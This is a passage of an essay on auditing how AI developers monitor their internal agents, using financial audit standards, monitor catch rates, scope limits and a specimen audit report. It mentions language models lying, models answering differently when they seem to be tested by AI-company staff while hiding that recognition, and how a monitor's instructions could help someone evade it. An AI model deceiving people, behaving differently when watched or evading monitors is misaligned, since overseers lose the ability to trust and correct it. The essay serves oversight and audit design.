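She still doesn't know whether the table is complete. Someone could have marked a serious flag as minor, or the monitor's output could have failed to reach the log. She can compare the table with the alert company's records and ask for a random sample of minor flags. She also hasn't shown that the reviewers made good decisions, because the passages she couldn't see may be the ones that matter. An internal auditor could read those passages and tell her whether they change her assessment.

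### How much access, data and computing power is enough

Goyal and colleagues point out that debates about auditing concentrate on access to models and tend to neglect how much data and computing power auditors get. They measured how far one of these resources could replace another in three tasks. In each task, they trained a neural network to act as the auditor, then varied how much of the audited model it could see, how many examples it had and how large it was, using its size as a proxy for computing power.

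| Task | What helped most | What more of the other resources did |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger network | Access to the model's internals made little difference |
| Detect a response taken from a different input | Access to the model's internals | More queries helped up to about 100 per model; a larger network rarely helped |
| Detect lies by language models | Access to the internal layer closest to the output | Deeper layers added almost nothing; more transcripts helped, mainly when the network couldn't see any layers |

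The lie-detection task shows most clearly how far extra transcripts can make up for a lack of access to a model's internal layers. Goyal and colleagues measured how often a network ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. It did so 90% of the time with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 92% with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 98% with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Thirty times as many transcripts therefore did not quite make up for a single layer, though an auditor who couldn't get the layer would still do fairly well. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between models. When the network had only the text of the replies, the figure ranged from 78% for one model to 91% for another, so an access rule based on one model might give auditors too little access to the next.

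These results were much worse for kinds of lie that the network hadn't seen in training. With full access and all the data, the average fell from 99% to 67%. More data sometimes made the results worse, possibly because the network learned the peculiarities of the lies it had trained on. Auditors of monitoring have the same problem, since a developer could give them thousands of examples of one kind of misconduct and they might still be poor at recognising another.

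Goyal and colleagues don't propose a general minimum level of access, and their results don't establish one for audits of monitoring. They studied access to the inside of a model, whereas an auditor of monitoring mostly needs access to logs, queues and staff. Two of their three tasks used tiny models, and the third used a standard set of lies instead of a real deployment. They suggest that other researchers use the same method to study documents, logs and the length of an audit.

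Still, their main recommendation applies to monitoring: rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. To check a claim about review times, an auditor needs dates for every flag but very little access to the model. To find out whether a monitor would catch a new kind of misconduct, she needs the live monitor, varied test cases and enough computing power to run them. An auditor who is offered full access to a developer's logs, but a budget that covers reading only one in a million, may be better off with less access and a bigger budget.

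### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary API access to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data or train another model to copy its abilities. Deeper access could reveal more. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who steals a remote auditor's password might be able to copy a model's weights or remove its safety controls. Working on site reduces that risk, but the auditor may learn how the company's engineers solve problems and would keep that knowledge after leaving.

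These risks are real, but developers already accept similar ones from their own staff. Charnock and colleagues note that an engineer may be able to move directly to a competitor, whereas a contract can require an auditor to wait before doing so. An auditor under strong enough restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than the engineer.

Developers also worry about lawsuits. An American court ordered Capital One to hand over its security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank. Plaintiffs could similarly use an auditor's notes against an AI developer, while a competitor that refused an audit would have no such notes. Charnock and colleagues fear that this could discourage voluntary assessments. They suggest agreeing beforehand on how to handle legal demands, but think developers will mostly have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing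 would be worthless. They are right, and the unfairness to companies that volunteer is another reason to make audits compulsory.

How good a reason a developer has to withhold information depends on what the auditor asks for. Model weights and training methods are extremely valuable, but an auditor rarely needs them to check monitoring. She does need the monitor's instructions and examples of what it misses. These could help someone evade the monitor, so it is reasonable to make her read them in a secure room. A table showing when employees opened each flag would be of almost no use to a competitor, so a developer that refuses to provide even that is probably protecting its reputation more than its technology.

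Security concerns can therefore justify strict rules about where and how an auditor examines evidence, but they seldom justify withholding all of it. A developer that refuses a request should offer one of the substitutes described here and explain why it chose that one. If no substitute gives the auditor enough evidence about a technical control, Gomez and colleagues recommend that she offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects her conclusions.

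## What an audit report can and cannot conclude

By the end of her work, an auditor might know that monitors missed 11 of 30,000 sampled runs, that they flagged 172 of 200 planted cases, and that the developer wouldn't let her into its training systems. She has to turn these findings into a conclusion for readers who can't see the evidence. Financial auditors have standard forms of conclusion, and most of them also suit audits of monitoring.

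### The four forms of opinion

An unqualified opinion states that a claim is true in all material respects, meaning that any errors are too minor to matter to readers. When an auditor can't state that, *AS 3105* (2017), a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, offers three alternatives. IRBA's *ISA 705 Revised* sets out the same three for international auditors.

In a qualified opinion, the auditor says the claim is true except for a particular matter. In an adverse opinion, she says it is false. In a disclaimer, she declines to give an opinion. Her choice depends on whether the evidence contradicts the claim or is missing, and on how much of the claim the problem affects.

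| | The problem affects a limited part of the claim | The problem affects the claim as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The evidence is missing | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the nature of an error as well as its size. Suppose a developer claims that monitors read at least 99% of runs in every category. The auditor confirms this for coding, data work and research, but finds that monitors read none of the 36,000 hacking tests. Because these were less than 0.1% of all runs, their number alone points to a qualified opinion. But if the company's strongest model spent those tests trying to break into computers, an adverse opinion would be reasonable.

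An auditor of monitoring should give a separate opinion on each claim, since her evidence will be stronger for some claims than for others. The IAASB's international standard *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* allows this, and requires auditors to weigh the evidence both for and against each claim.

The revised international standard on fraud adds a "stand-back" step, according to a circular from ICAP, Pakistan's institute of chartered accountants. Before concluding, the auditor reassesses the risk of fraud and asks whether she has enough evidence. An auditor of safety monitoring could use this step to list who at the developer could have altered each record she relied on.

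A disclaimer can be the right result of competent work. Apollo Research's list of its assessments, *Scheming research*, has something close to one in its entry for an Anthropic model: "We declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6." A full disclaimer also gives the reason, because readers should react differently if the auditor ran out of time than if the developer refused to share its logs. Homewood and colleagues note that a vague commitment can also be the reason.

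### A specimen report

The invented developer below claimed that monitors read at least 99.9% of its agents' runs within an hour and that they catch at least 80% of serious misconduct.

> **Independent report on Example AI's monitoring of its internal agents, 1 July to 30 September 2026.** We give an unqualified opinion, with reasonable assurance, on *coverage outside training*: monitors read the complete logs of at least 99.9% of agent runs there within an hour. We compiled our own list of 47 million runs from computing bills and access records, and checked 30,000 at random. Monitors had missed 11. We give no opinion on *coverage of training*, because Example AI refused us access to its training systems to protect trade secrets. It says that agents completed about 3 million runs there, 6% of the total, and that monitors read nearly all of them, but we could not check either statement. If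 monitors read none of these runs, which involved the company's most capable unreleased model, they covered about 94% of its agent activity, not 99.9%. We give an unqualified opinion, with reasonable assurance, on *detection of planted cases*. In October, we planted 200 harmless cases of four kinds outside training, and monitors flagged 172, or 86%. The 95% confidence interval for similar cases is about 80% to 90%. The monitors had used the settings we tested since 14 September. We give no opinion on *detection of real misconduct*. We had no representative sample of it, so we cannot say whether monitors catch 80% of it. We tested nothing after 31 October 2026. Our conclusion on detection lapses if Example AI changes its monitors or gives its staff a more capable agent, and our conclusion on coverage lapses if agents start to run in a new place.

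Example AI might announce that auditors had confirmed 99.9% coverage, even though the report supports that figure only for runs outside training. To guard against such announcements, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary of an audit together with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

### Wording a scope limitation

If the training systems were closed to an auditor, writing that her conclusions were "subject to the agreed terms of access" would not make this clear. The PCAOB bans "subject to" in qualified opinions because it considers the phrase not clear or forceful enough, and requires "except" or "exception" instead.

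It also rejects the wording "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because readers need to know what the auditors might have missed because of the limitation. An acceptable version would be "except for any unread runs that we might have found had we been able to examine the training systems".

But even this version would be too generous to Example AI if the auditor had to give one opinion on its whole coverage claim. The claim allows monitors to miss 50,000 of 50 million runs, and the auditor couldn't check 3 million, which is 60 times as many. Those unchecked runs could include enough misses to make the claim false, so she would have to disclaim an opinion on all of it. The PCAOB also says that auditors should ordinarily disclaim when the client significantly restricts the audit. By giving separate conclusions, she can report what she established about the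 other 47 million runs.

To judge how much a limitation matters, readers need to know what the auditor couldn't examine, who decided that and why, how much activity went unexamined, how dangerous that activity was, and how much the limitation could change the result. The auditor should write this explanation herself. The PCAOB doesn't let a company explain the scope of an audit in the notes to its financial statements.

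A developer can also avoid a scope limitation by narrowing the subject of the audit. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor asked to report only on a company's balance sheet has no scope limitation if she can see all the information underlying it. Similarly, if Example AI had asked for an opinion only on runs outside training, it could have received an unqualified opinion that didn't mention the 3 million. The auditor should therefore list the main activities that the subject leaves out.

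Apollo's pilot at OpenAI has an agreed scope, and Infobae reports that even within it, OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo's reports will include the questions it couldn't assess, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. The reports would be more useful if they separated questions outside the agreed scope from those that OpenAI prevented Apollo from answering.

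A developer can limit an audit without refusing any of the auditor's requests. If it deletes logs after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in October can't examine July's logs. When evidence once existed but is unavailable because of a company's retention policy, the PCAOB treats this as grounds for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of opinion.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite the PCAOB's standard as a precedent, but it mostly tells auditors to disclaim an opinion, which is more cautious than assuming the worst. I think the cautious approach is better for the opinion itself. An auditor who hasn't seen the training systems doesn't know whether they have monitors, and she would damage her credibility if she wrongly said they had none. She can still report that the developer gave no good reason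 for refusing access, and readers can draw their own inference.

An auditor whose work was limited in scope should still report any faults she knows about. The IAASB requires an auditor who has both a scope limitation and evidence of a material error to describe both. For example, if she couldn't access the training systems but an engineer showed her that the monitors on those systems had been off all August, she should report both facts.

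### Conclusions that the evidence doesn't support

A good audit can establish that a control existed, that it operated on the sampled population, and that it handled the sampled cases properly during the audited period. Auditors can easily write a slightly stronger conclusion that the same evidence doesn't support.

| Supported by the evidence | Not supported |
|---|---|
| We found no incident missing from the register | No other incident occurred |
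| Monitors flagged 172 of 200 planted cases of four kinds | Monitors would catch misconduct unlike these cases |
| The control operated from July to September | The control will work after the next change |
| The records that we compared agreed with one another | Nobody falsified the records |

Suppose reviewers found no misconduct all quarter, and that the whole chain brings 58% of bad runs to a reviewer in time, as in the earlier example. A single bad run would have had a 42% chance of being missed, two would both have been missed 18% of the time, and four would all have been missed 3% of the time (0.42⁴). The auditor could use these figures to rule out four or more bad runs only if the chain catches real misconduct as often as planted cases and each miss is unrelated to the others. Misses may well be related, because an agent that the monitors overlook once may repeat the same act hundreds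 of times.

Results from planted cases of misconduct may not apply to other kinds, and OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

A model's behaviour can depend on who it thinks is testing it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models when the models don't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples don't help people anticipate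 new problems. Both are right, and an auditor who uses both random samples and tests designed to anticipate new problems should report the results separately.

Several people acting together can hide something from an auditor who compares records. If the engineer who runs the logs, the head of monitoring and the person who keeps the computing accounts all leave out the same project, their lists will match. Brundage and colleagues expect that even a high-assurance audit, their third level, could miss collusion among several parties.

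Financial auditors warn clients about this kind of problem in advance. IFAC's *Conforming Amendments to Other ISAs* suggests that the letter setting out an audit's terms mention the "unavoidable risk" that comes from the limits of audits and of internal controls. But according to ICAP, the revised fraud standard states that such limits don't reduce the auditor's duty to obtain persuasive evidence. For example, an auditor who ignored two contradictory sets of records can't blame the limits of auditing.

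### How quickly findings go out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". Suppose a developer changes its monitoring every week, and each change has a 2% chance of making a particular finding false. The chance that the finding is still true is 77% after a quarter (0.98¹³) but only 35% after a year (0.98⁵²). If the chance per change is 5%, these figures fall to 51% and 7%. Nobody has published the real rate, but findings should stay true for longer if the developer tests every change before using it.

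Auditors normally have no duty to keep testing after they sign. Under the IAASB standard, they must respond only if they later learn of facts that might have changed their report. A lawsuit could produce such facts. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The allegation is unproven, but if documents in such a case revealed an incident during an audited quarter, the auditor would have to reconsider her report.

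METR (2026) separately reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, explained the differences in an appendix, and promised another review if later changes materially affected its opinions. In May, METR (2026) did the same for its review of Anthropic's arguments about automated research. This keeps a review current with the document it assesses, but a developer can change a monitor without editing any document.

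Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. In the 2025 sabotage report that METR reviewed, Anthropic similarly argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. If monitoring changes weekly, a single set of conditions for the whole report would keep all of it permanently under review. Attaching conditions to each finding is better, because new instructions for a monitor would then suspend the finding on detection but not the one on coverage.

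The auditor could restore a suspended finding by running 50 unseen test cases. This test would almost certainly reveal a fall in the catch rate from 86% to 60%, but it would often miss a fall to 80%, so she would still need to run the full test occasionally.

The periodic, event-triggered and continuous reviews that Brundage and colleagues propose can each miss something.

| Type of review | Best suited to | What it can miss |
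|---|---|---|
| Periodic, such as every six months | Staffing, authority to stop agents, handling of incidents | Anything that goes wrong after the visit |
| Event-triggered, such as after a new model or an incident | Whether monitoring still works after a major change | Small changes that nobody considers an event |
| Continuous and mostly automated | Unread runs, waiting times, changes to settings | Problems that nobody designed a check for, and faults in the logs it uses |

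Even in the most thorough option that Homewood and colleagues suggest, compliance reviews happen only every 12 months. That may be enough for a framework that changes once a year, but at a 2% weekly failure rate, a finding that monitoring works would probably be false before the next review. Continuous checks take few resources to run once built, and the auditor can use their results to decide when to return.

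Brundage and colleagues expect companies to be able to correct problems before an audit's results are published. This is good for safety, but a report that describes only the repaired system would hide how the control performed during the audited period. If monitors missed a whole category of runs until the auditor pointed this out on 20 September, her opinion on the quarter should still include the gap and then note that the developer has since closed it.

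The next report should say whether each earlier finding is still open, has been fixed according to the developer, has been fixed according to the auditor's own test, or has recurred. So far, only OpenAI has reported that its repairs after the summer review worked. The further monitoring assessment that OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on could confirm this independently if its scope includes retesting the same weaknesses.

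### False confidence and too few auditors

Critics worry that readers will ignore these qualifications and remember only that the developer passed. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. CDT says the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit of monitoring could fail in the same way if it covered only coding agents, and the developer could still present the result to customers or a court as proof that it had taken care.

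The science is also weak. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators move from single models to systems and then to groups of agents. Internal deployment has moved in the same direction. Nobody knows how often two auditors with the same evidence about monitoring would reach the same opinion. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring this, and giving two teams the same logs and comparing their reports would be a fairly easy test.

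People who can do these audits are also scarce. NPR quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Few organisations have that range of staff. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews but low on AI expertise, and specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo the opposite. The two could work together, but it may then be less clear who is responsible for a mistake.

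Audits may need fewer people than it seems. Two reviewers spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring, or six person-weeks. Doing the same every quarter at five developers would take 120 person-weeks a year, the work of about three full-time employees. A full audit of coverage, detection and review might need ten times as much work, or roughly 30 people. That is a lot for this field, but the harder problem is finding people who understand these systems and have no ties to the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues propose training and accrediting academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

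The main reply to these criticisms is that without external audits, the public would have only the developer's word. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are still among the industry's best evidence about safety. The summer review of OpenAI's monitoring supports his view. Its estimate of coverage spanned a wide range but still gave readers good reason to question the company's own figure.

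This reply works only for reports that state their limits and reach the public. Readers who learn only that an unnamed auditor was satisfied may be worse off than with no audit, because they will trust the developer more without knowing what the auditor checked. Managers inside the company may also want to use a good report to justify giving agents more access. The IAASB requires auditors to warn readers when the criteria they used were designed for one purpose and may not suit another. An auditor who has tested one quarter's monitoring of agents with limited permissions should therefore warn that the report isn't evidence that agents can safely be allowed to launch training runs.
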